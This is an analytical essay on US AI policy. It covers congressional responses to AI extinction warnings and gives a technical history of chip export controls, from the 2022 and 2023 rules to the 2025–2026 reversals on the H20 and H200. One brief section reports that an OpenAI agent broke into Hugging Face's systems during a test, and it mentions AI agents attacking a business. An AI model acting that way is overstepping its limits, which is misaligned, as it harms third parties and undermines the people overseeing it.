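People in the AI safety network disagree about what the obstacle is. Gabriel Alfour, who wrote *The Compendium* with Connor Leahy (ControlAI's US director) and others, is among those who think most officials have never heard the case. If so, advocates should mainly tell as many of them as possible, in plain words. García Martínez agrees, and quotes Jason Green-Lowe, who says at least five congressional offices were very surprised to learn in December 2024 that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A five-minute briefing can fix that kind of gap. A package that Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced in April 2026 includes support for AI whistleblowers, though there is no evidence that the meetings with those offices led to it.

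Others think officials have heard enough and aren't persuaded, don't trust the people warning them, or lack the political will to act. Some also worry that clumsy advocates will do lasting harm. Before going to Washington, Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people working on AI governance. Most were unsure, several were encouraging, and one fairly prominent person asked Orpheus not to go. Orpheus came back thinking this caution had gone too far and discouraged people from saying what they believed.

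The British figures support both sides. If four out of five parliamentarians barely knew the subject, and a third of those briefed then signed a statement about extinction, many evidently only needed to hear the case. But the other two thirds heard it from a practised speaker and didn't sign.

A rough calculation shows why it matters where people drop out. Suppose 30% of the 535 members of Congress have heard the case properly, a third of those accept it, and 10% of those who accept it make it a priority. That leaves about five members. Briefing everyone else would raise the number to about 18. Getting every member who already accepts the case to make it a priority would raise it to about 53, without a single new briefing. (Only the one third comes from data, and it comes from Britain.)

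The calculation slightly understates Alfour's case because it ignores how support spreads between colleagues. But it does show that telling more people can have only a limited effect. By September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been in the news for days, most members had presumably heard that some AI researchers fear extinction, but they may still not have known the reasons.

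### Party

If ignorance were the main obstacle, Congress should have moved closer to agreement as its members learned more. Instead the parties moved apart. In mid-2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS sorted 256 members by their bills and public statements on AI, as generally positive, generally critical or mixed. (The party totals she gives, 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, add up to 255.)

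| | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generally positive about AI | nearly 70% | under 15% |
| Generally critical of AI | under 15% | nearly 60% |

Mathur calls her method "inherently subjective", and it covers less than half of Congress. Her categories partly measure ordinary party differences over regulation, since a member could count as positive for wanting faster power plant permits or as critical for wanting to keep state AI laws. She also moved about a dozen Democrats from critical to mixed after their offices objected. Even so, only a very large error could account for the whole gap.

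Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, said that President Trump's hands-off approach had set Congress back. A Republican who follows the president on AI may know as much about it as a Democrat who opposes him. Many Republicans also depart from that approach. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a House Republican proposal to halt state AI rules for ten years, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley is one of the harshest critics of AI companies.

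Party may also affect how much politicians use research. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, examined which documents from congressional committees and think tanks cite scientific papers. Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite science as Republican-controlled ones, and left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely as right-leaning ones. A citation doesn't prove that anyone read the paper or changed their mind because of it, and some committees may cite research to support what they had already decided. But the study suggests that the same report on AI could have different effects depending on which party controls the committee.

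### Money

Campaign money could also explain some of the reluctance. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Mathur that the industry's election spending "obviously affects members of Congress". When Mathur emailed members to check her labels, anxious Democratic press aides called to say that "critical" was too simple. Dave Min of California, who had warned of "a revolution on our hands" at a roundtable, sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". The only Republican office that asked for a change wanted its boss moved from mixed to very positive.

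That may be right, but the phone calls don't prove it. Many Democrats also worry about China, and some sincerely have mixed views. A link between money and votes wouldn't prove it either, since donors like to give to politicians who already agree with them. Better evidence would be whether members changed position after receiving the money.

Personal investments may also influence members of Congress. Members have to disclose their share trades, so a researcher could check whether those who own shares in AI or chip companies vote differently on bills that would hurt those companies. Nearly unanimous committee votes, like the one on the AI Overwatch Act, aren't much use for this. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions, according to Lau and colleagues, but the investigation alone doesn't show that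 they did.

### Did the incidents of 2026 do more than briefings?

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in at its systems on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agent was responsible. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing advanced models the same day, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 23 July, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down.

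Two days is very little time to write a bill, and this one fits the break-in badly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers incidents outside structured testing, and systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began during one of OpenAI's own tests and involved an unreleased model. The sponsors may have drafted the text beforehand or not yet known how the break-in happened.

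Both of them also knew the subject already, so the break-in probably gave them an opportunity to act more than a reason to. This suggests that briefings can help in a more modest but real way, by preparing a few members to use a crisis when it comes.

Other members responded more directly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face break-in when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Hawley opened his investigation because of the break-in.

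The biggest reaction came in September, after Coxon resigned. Within three days of his post, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a few Republicans, called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were negotiating a safety bill, and that people with knowledge of the talks said Coxon was a large part of the reason. But aides told Roll Call that the bill built on one from the previous Congress (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026), so Coxon may have done more to revive the effort than to start it.

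Coxon's post was also an explanation, though much shorter than a 45-minute briefing. Orpheus had raised the risk of extinction with aides three years earlier. But Coxon had worked at two of the companies, had given up his shares in Anthropic to speak, and was writing less than two months after AI agents had attacked a real business. The effects of these three circumstances cannot be separated, but they mostly concern attention and credibility, and the post added little new technical information.

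His warning didn't persuade everyone. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker also thought it "would be a waste" to have committee staff learn a lot about AI when a special committee could do it for them. More briefings would probably have little effect on that office.

A bill can also follow a briefing without resulting from it. Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress in September at Sanders's invitation and told them there might be only a year left to put safeguards in place, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, as PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported.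 Sanders and Casar had already announced their plan on 3 September, before Hinton spoke and before Coxon resigned. ControlAI asks for a similar ban, but there is no sign that its meetings produced the bill.

### What had become law by December 2026

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported position | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
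| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers keep a way to shut systems down | In a House committee, 26 November | Broadband Breakfast |
| FRONTIER Act | Require published risk plans, incident reports and outside reviews | One of its two authors rewriting it, November | Lau and colleagues |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have NIST write guidance on tracking and controlling AI agents | Announced but not introduced, 16 September | WLRN |
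| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz's bill | Set safety rules, with details still unpublished | In negotiation, 15 September | Roll Call |
| Ban on superintelligence | Permanently ban its development | Proposed, 4 December | AP |

Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images in 2025, with a House vote of 409 to 2. The law addressed a harm that already had many victims, so members didn't need to accept any forecast about AI to vote for it.

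The delay in 2026 was partly due to the congressional calendar. The House had only four working days left before the election when Coxon's warning was in the news. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try to pass his kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably right after it too.

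Republican leaders also didn't want to act. House Speaker Mike Johnson had heard the warning but rejected it, saying that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. According to Roll Call, Republican senators didn't discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon resigned.

Obernolte's slow progress is especially hard to explain by a lack of knowledge. He has a graduate degree in AI and belongs to the party that controlled both chambers. He and Lori Trahan split up their Great American AI Act because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 of the resulting bills got through the House Science Committee in July and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.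 Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process".

Congress moved faster on data centres' electricity costs, which voters can see on their bills. In November voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the costs of data centres' electricity use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill still needed a final vote, but few of the senators who voted to advance it would have needed an explanation of how AI works to do so.

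Meanwhile, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte hadn't agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues report that her version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal rules, while the original would have overridden stronger ones as well. Her version would also make companies disclose when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Both had worked on the bill for months, so they probably didn't disagree because either misunderstood it.

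## What did officials have to understand to write the chip export controls?

Congress has not yet passed a law regulating the most advanced AI models, but the United States has had detailed, binding rules on AI chips since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued them under its existing powers, so a fairly small group of officials could settle the details without first explaining them to Congress.

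The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) aimed to keep advanced computing out of China's work on nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, military planning and mass surveillance. But an exporter can't tell from a chip whether the buyer will simulate a warhead or train a chatbot. Nor can the exporter rely on the buyer's name, because China deliberately shares technology between its civilian companies and its armed forces. The bureau therefore needed a chip property that a seller could look up in a brochure and that closely tracked what the government wanted to limit. Choosing the wrong property would block harmless sales or let dangerous ones continue.

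Officials also had to understand where chips are made. When the first Trump administration restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, suppliers replied that their goods weren't American exports because they weren't shipped from the United States, according to The Wire China. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS used the same rule for AI chips in 2022. Without it, the controls could have missed most of Nvidia's best chips, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them.

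### Three kinds of speed

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and running the model uses them to produce text. Both mainly involve multiplying and adding, but they place different demands on a chip.

| Property | What it measures | In training | In running a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processing speed | Calculations per second | Usually the main limit | Matters most for long prompts and many users at once |
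| Connection speed | How fast chips exchange data with each other | Matters a lot, because thousands of chips have to keep combining their results | Matters when a model is too big for one chip |
| Memory bandwidth | How fast a chip moves data between its memory and its processors | Matters less, because the chip uses each weight many times after fetching it | Often the main limit for a single user |

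Memory bandwidth is the hardest of these to grasp. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip typically has to fetch every weight from memory and uses each one for only one multiplication and one addition, so the processors spend most of their time waiting. In training, the chip works through thousands of tokens together, so it fetches a weight once and uses it thousands of times.

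### The 2022 rule and Nvidia's answer

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it passed two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800. BIS calculated the score by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works with. Chips usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the score comes out about the same for both.

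The second threshold was a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second. BIS counted data going to and from other chips but explicitly left out "volatile memories", which hold the data a processor is working on. Memory bandwidth therefore had no effect on whether a chip needed a licence. For most chips over both thresholds, BIS would deny licence applications by default.

The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, had a score of 4,992 and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have based both thresholds on that chip. The newer H100 far exceeded them.

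Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. They kept the processing speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections to other chips. A third chip for China, the H20, came later. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications for the fastest common version of the A100 and H100, and widely reported figures for the three chips for China.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, 2023 rule |
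| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |

Slower connections hamper training because chips may sit idle waiting for each other's results, but engineers can reduce the wait. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an issue brief from a law and economics research centre, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this by programming 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips. Even if those 20 units did nothing else, the H800 would still have a processing score of about 13,400, nearly three times the threshold.

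The same brief later attributes the H800's handicap to its memory bandwidth, which was the same as the H100's. The mistake is easy to make because people use "bandwidth" for both the speed of a chip's memory and the speed of the connections between chips. But an official who repeated it would look for the loophole in the wrong specification.

### The 2023 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this loophole in a second rule, released in October 2023 and effective that November. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips the first rule didn't cover could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. A senior official told reporters that the changes were "really focused" on closing loopholes and dealing with new technical developments, Export Compliance Daily reported.

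The new rule dropped the connection test, so slowing a chip's connections no longer helped. Even BIS was confusing on this point. In its reply to one commenter, it stated that it was keeping the test, but the new definition of a controlled chip doesn't contain one. A legal summary in the National Law Review also treats the test as gone. (BIS did keep a connection test for a category of less powerful chips, which may be how the mistake happened.)

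BIS also gave the processing score a clearer definition and a new name, total processing performance. Companies had complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for an "operation", and BIS accepted that the first rule was ambiguous. The new formula is:

> Total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

The 2 is there because each step contains one multiplication and one addition. Such details can greatly change a chip's score. Nvidia's brochure for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but the chip reaches that figure only when it can skip half the weights because they are zero. BIS requires the figure without this shortcut, which is 1,979 trillion. An official who used the brochure's figure would double the chip's score.

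The biggest addition was performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying more small chips and combining them to match the power of larger ones. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100 design into four equal chips. Each would have a total processing performance of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit. But each would have a quarter of the H100's 814 square millimetres, so its density would be about 19, the same as the H100's and far above the density limit.

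The rule has two tiers. For data-centre chips going to China, they work like this:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | What the seller must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | Any | Apply for a licence, which BIS will probably refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Apply for a licence, which BIS will probably refuse |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection |
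| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection |

The notices were meant partly to collect information about sales of less advanced chips, according to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule doesn't cover chips that score below 1,600, whatever their density. If Nvidia cut the H100 into ten chips instead of four, each would score 1,583 and be exempt. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which would be expensive and slow, so BIS may reasonably have decided that this wasn't worth controlling.

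### The H20 on two measures

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just under the lower tier. Its total processing performance was 2,368, about 1% below the limit of 2,400. It reportedly used the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with much of the processing power switched off, so its density was about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence or even a notice. The H20 also had the same connection speed as the H100 and faster memory.

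To compare the two chips on the government's measure, multiply their 8-bit speeds by 8:

- **H100:** 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- **H20:** 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing speed. A company would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100 in training, and more if splitting the work across chips slowed it down.

Now suppose that someone runs a model with 70 billion weights and that each weight takes up one byte. The model is then 70 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of either chip. Since the chip has to fetch all 70 gigabytes for every token, dividing memory bandwidth by the size of the model gives the most tokens it can write per second for one user:

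- **H100:** 3,350 ÷ 70 = about 48 tokens per second
- **H20:** 4,000 ÷ 70 = about 57 tokens per second

At roughly three quarters of an English word per token, that is at most 36 words per second for the H100 and 43 for the H20, though real systems are slower. The H20, which the government let Nvidia sell freely, is about 19% faster at this task than the banned H100.

This calculation stops working when a chip serves many people at once. The chip can fetch each weight once and use it for everyone's next token, so with enough users the processors become the limit. Each token takes about 140 billion operations (two for each weight), which caps the H20 at about 2,110 tokens per second across all users and the H100 at about 14,100.

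| Users served at once | H100, total tokens per second | H20, total tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 20 | 960 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 4,790 | 2,110 |

On these figures the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 users. The real number would probably be higher, because the chip also stores and fetches data about each conversation, which favours the H20's larger and faster memory. The H100 is also much better at reading a long document, because the words of a prompt can be processed together. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so dividing by the full size of the model would give too low an answer.

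Which chip is better at running AI therefore depends on how a company uses it. An official who knew only the processing scores would reasonably but wrongly think the H20 was a weak chip, and one who had seen only the single-user result would wrongly think the export controls had achieved nothing.

### The experts who designed the rules

Some of the officials behind the controls had worked on these questions for years. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had written reports at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank then led by Jason Matheny, that called for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. Chris McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and whose 750-page report recommended export controls in 2021. The Wire China reports that all five had joined the Biden administration by the end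 of that year, and former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect of the policy.

Expert arguments did reach government in this case, and much of the money behind them came from the AI safety network, through Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET. But these experts took government jobs and had the backing of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, so they didn't have to compress their case into half an hour with an aide.

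The experts also had to persuade officials of less than MIRI does. Officials already worried about China's military, so the experts mainly had to show that advanced AI needed advanced chips and that America and its allies controlled the supply. Officials didn't have to believe that AI might escape human control. The chip rules are good evidence that a technical argument can succeed in Washington, but they don't show that officials accepted the network's warnings about extinction.

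Industry specialists advised on the details. BIS has technical advisory committees that include people from industry, and it consulted them hurriedly before the 2022 rule. After publication it worked with them much more closely, and one committee helped write the new definition of total processing performance. BIS also received 43 public comments on the rule, covering 78 topics. One commenter complained that BIS hadn't seemed ready to explain the rule to the public. Another thought only a small group could fully understand it. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

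One of the comments came from a member of Congress, who passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad and would disrupt American industry. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, the comment urged the agency to keep the controls focused but didn't question any of the thresholds. The member may have understood the thresholds, but didn't need to in order to help the constituent.

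Chip companies know a great deal about chips, and their engineers are often best able to predict how the companies would get around a rule. But the companies also want to sell chips. A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more influence over where officials drew it if the company had taken a different approach.

### Ignorance, compromise or the limits of any threshold?

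There is some evidence that officials' limited understanding of chips may have contributed to the A800 and H800. BIS wrote in 2023 that it had "learned" over the previous year that other chips were nearly as good for training. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at BIS under President Biden, told The Wire China that officials had done their best with information that kept changing.

But some of what officials didn't know was hard for anyone to know. How much a slow connection between chips reduces performance depends on the software, and DeepSeek's engineers had to write unusual code to get around it. BIS was also short of time because it wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100. It later argued that a six-month delay would have let them stockpile equipment and parts. It avoided that delay, but then left the A800 and H800 on sale for about a year.

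The connection test may also have been a deliberate compromise. Biden had told his team to "use a scalpel". Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released the same month as the rule, has a processing score of about 5,300, but it stayed legal under the test because it lacks fast connections to other chips. With a processing test alone, BIS would have had to ban the card or write an exception for it. BIS did write an exception in 2023, which lets sellers of such cards notify it instead of applying for a licence.

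The following year, officials argued for months about the new threshold. According to one person who spoke to The Wire China, the Commerce Department proposed a compromise that would let Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but three other agencies and the White House refused. By then everyone in the discussion presumably knew what an A800 could do. If that account is right, they disagreed about how much of that capability China should have.

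Ignorance explains the H20 even less well. In 2022 BIS had considered memory connections closely enough to exclude them by name. In 2023 it told chip factories to treat high-bandwidth memory, together with more than 50 billion transistors, as a warning sign that a design might be an advanced AI chip that needed a licence. But it didn't make high-bandwidth memory itself a reason to control a chip.

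The most likely reason is that BIS was targeting chips for training large AI models, as the 2023 rule repeatedly says, and processing speed is a good measure of how useful a chip is for training. The H20 is poor at training, so by that standard the rule worked. The target then came to look too narrow. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, became prominent in 2024 and need far more computing power to run. Reinforcement learning has also blurred the line between training a model and running it, because the model has to generate a huge number of attempts during training. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China as a separate component, but it did not restrict the H20. Biden officials told The Wire China that they would have banned it eventually. That is easy to say in hindsight, and the decision passed to the next administration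 in January 2025.

Some critics think the controls target the wrong thing. The Internet Governance Project, which opposes them, argues that a country's strength depends on how widely it uses AI across its economy, not on who has the fastest chips. Someone who can calculate every score in this section correctly could still agree with that argument.

BIS could have added a limit on memory bandwidth in 2023. If it had chosen two terabytes per second, the H20 would have needed a licence, but Nvidia could then have designed a chip with 1.9. A company can design a chip just below any fixed threshold, and one that loses a large market has a strong reason to do so. A stricter limit would still have helped, because the best legal chip would have been worse. But officials would have had to keep updating the limit as chips and software changed, which takes specialists and time.

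In the 2023 rule, BIS also asked the public about an approach that would rely less on speed limits. A manufacturer might build chips that work at full speed in a group of up to 256 but can barely exchange data with anything outside the group. Each chip would hold secret digital keys in tamper-proof hardware and use them to recognise the rest of its group. A customer could then train small and medium-sized models but couldn't join thousands of chips to train a very large one. BIS asked how much this would cost, how long it would take and whether anyone would buy the chips. It had just spent a year dealing with the A800, so it also wanted designs that would be difficult to circumvent.

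## Did poor understanding cause the reversals on chip exports in 2025 and 2026?

Within six months of taking over the H20 question in January 2025, the Trump administration blocked sales of the chip to China and then allowed them again. It later approved a much more powerful chip. Poor understanding probably explains only a small part of these reversals. Someone who understood the chips perfectly could have given the same reasons officials gave for loosening the controls, although one large gap in the rules does look like a mistake.

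### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's. Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion in market value, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

The cost that everyone quoted came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model from which it built R1. DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia designed to stay within the 2022 rule. It counted 2.788 million hours of chip time and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

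> 2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5.576 million

That is about 57 days of work for 2,048 chips. DeepSeek stated plainly that its cost figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek priced the chips as if it had rented them. Buying 2,048 H800s at a guessed price of $30,000 each would cost about $61 million, or 11 times DeepSeek's figure.

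Discussion in Washington mostly left out these details. A week after the release, President Trump told House Republicans that a Chinese company had found a faster and much cheaper method, which he considered good news. That spring the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, wrote in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that DeepSeek had built its model "at a fraction of the cost of its rivals", without saying which costs it was comparing. Setting $5.6 million against the billions an American company spends on AI in a year means comparing one training run with a whole business. Including the missing costs makes the result less astonishing, but V3 was still very cheap to train for its quality.

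Opponents took DeepSeek as proof that the controls had failed. Phenomenal World describes a catch-22 in which the controls were pointless if DeepSeek had managed without American chips and ineffective if it had smuggled them in. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. At his confirmation hearing on 29 January, Howard Lutnick, now the Commerce Secretary, also said that DeepSeek had found ways around the controls, but he wanted tougher controls.

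Supporters of the controls pointed to the work DeepSeek had done to get around the H800's slow connections. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, notes that leaders at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have publicly called the shortage of advanced chips a major constraint. He told the Senate Banking Committee that these complaints and the efforts to smuggle chips are signs of "a policy that is biting".

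The catch-22 also leaves out the possibility that DeepSeek bought its H800s while they were still legal. In that case, V3 shows what a good team could do with chips that the first rule failed to cover, but it provides little evidence of how well the later rule worked.

An official who mistook $5.6 million for the full cost of DeepSeek's model could easily conclude that access to chips hardly matters, which would be a consequential misunderstanding. But cheaper training also helps American companies, which can apply the same methods to far more chips. The administration's first decision on China after DeepSeek was to tighten the chip controls, so the episode evidently hadn't persuaded it to abandon them.

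### The decisions in order

Most of the dates below come from Feith and from Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*. The rest come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

| Date | What the administration did | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Blocked sales of the H20 to China | Khawam |
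| May 2025 | Stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Feith |
| July 2025 | Announced that it would allow H20 sales again | Khawam |
| August 2025 | Agreed with Nvidia and its rival AMD that they would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales | Korea JoongAng Daily |
| December 2025 | Announced that it would allow sales of the H200, with a 25% charge | Khawam |
| January 2026 | Replaced a presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review | Khawam |
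| May 2026 | Stated that Chinese companies outside China need a licence for the most advanced chips | Feith |
| November 2026 | Announced limits on shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | The Standard |

The AI Diffusion Rule, one of the Biden administration's last acts, sorted countries into three tiers. ITIF complained that it would cap the number of advanced chips going to 120 countries, including close partners such as Israel and India. The Trump administration dropped the rule just before it was due to take effect on 15 May.

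The H200 matters much more for China than the H20. It matches the H100's processing speed, has faster memory, and has a processing score nearly seven times the H20's. The January rule required exporters to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers vet their own users to keep the military out. It also capped shipments of each chip at half of its American sales. Khawam calculates that under the rule China could still buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

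Very few of these chips seem to have reached China, because the Chinese government didn't want its companies to buy them on these terms. It told them to avoid the H20 and then to pause orders for the H200. Feith says China had received no H200s by April 2026. Nvidia reported in August that it had licences for some sales but that Beijing was restricting them, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). By December Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China.

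### Why informed people disagree

Feith, a senior fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, argues that computing power will probably decide the AI race and that China is short of it. By his figures, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced computing power as the United States in 2026. Selling China better chips would fill that shortage.

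He argues that China builds its own industries whether or not the United States imposes controls. It came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. He also thinks a large share of the Chinese chip market is the wrong goal, because Chinese companies could use American chips to train better models and build cloud services, then compete with American companies everywhere else.

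ITIF doubts that American customers alone can pay the high cost of designing each new generation of chips. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion from the H20 block. Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers gained customers who could no longer rely on American suppliers, along with state support such as a 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) investment fund. ITIF also considers it unfair to penalise Nvidia for designing a chip that followed the rules, and warns that sudden rule changes lead customers everywhere to look for other suppliers.

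The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) similarly argues that Congress is so concerned with holding China back that it has forgotten what made America a leader.

ITIF supports some controls. It would keep advanced technology from the Chinese military and work with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking machines, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." Feith also thinks chipmaking equipment may be the most important thing to control. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether selling finished chips to China slows Huawei, by taking its customers, enough to justify speeding up China's AI companies.

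Events since 2025 favour Feith on some points. ITIF reported that analysts expected a new Huawei chip to match the H100 in 2025. In June 2026 Feith said an even newer one still lagged behind the H100. Beijing's refusal to buy also suggests it will protect its own chipmakers whatever Washington allows. But the effects ITIF fears most, lower spending on research and the gradual growth of foreign rivals, would take longer than a year to appear. Smuggling also makes the controls hard to judge. Feith cites estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s or their equivalent into China by the end of 2025, perhaps a third of the country's computing power.

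People who know the subject can also make mistakes about the chips. ITIF describes the H20 as comparable to the H100, with slightly more memory. The H20 does have more memory, but it is much slower at processing. The mistake weakens ITIF's argument, because a chip that matched the H100 would have been an obvious one to block.

### Did officials misjudge the chips?

If ignorance had caused the reversals, officials should have loosened the rules for chips whose power they underestimated. The H20 partly fits this pattern. When Lutnick defended the July decision to allow H20 sales, he told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. That is fair for training, but the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it can run a model for a single user faster. Lutnick may not have known this, or he may have known and simplified the comparison for a short television interview.

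Feith says memory bandwidth is what makes the H20 useful for running AI on a large scale. The April block suggests that people in the administration knew this, because the chip's low processing score alone would have given them no reason to stop it.

The H200 is a better test because it is strong in both processing power and memory, so confusion about memory could not have made it look weak. By approving it, the administration gave up the argument that China was getting only inferior chips. The conditions it set on military users show that it knew the chip was sensitive.

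Officials may still have been wrong about whether the conditions would work. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that the certifications would be hard to verify because a buyer can move chips once they are inside China. Chris McGuire, who worked on the Biden administration's controls, argued that no policy could be permissive, enforceable and safe at the same time. Lutnick responded to such doubts in February by telling Congress that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed terms.

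The best evidence of poor understanding comes from the end of the Diffusion Rule. Since 2022, the export controls had covered Chinese companies inside and outside China. In January 2025 the Biden administration folded those restrictions into the new rule. Feith explains that when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule without replacing it, the part about Chinese companies abroad apparently lapsed too. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could then buy servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia's newest chips at the time, even as Trump kept saying that China could not have them.

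The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, says in a policy brief that the Commerce Department "belatedly acknowledged" the problem in May 2026, after Chinese firms had been able to buy the chips without a licence for over a year (FDD (2026)). No one in the administration had an obvious reason to want this. The chips were better than any it had agreed to sell, it received no share of the revenue, and it got nothing from Beijing in return. The simplest explanation is that the people who dropped the rule didn't realise everything it contained.

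But that is a failure to understand regulations rather than chips. A trade lawyer could have found the gap quickly, and knowing more about memory bandwidth wouldn't have helped. BIS was also in turmoil during 2025, so it may have had staff who could see the gap but nobody with the time or authority to close it. Feith has asked Congress to find out what was shipped, to whom, and what BIS told the sellers.

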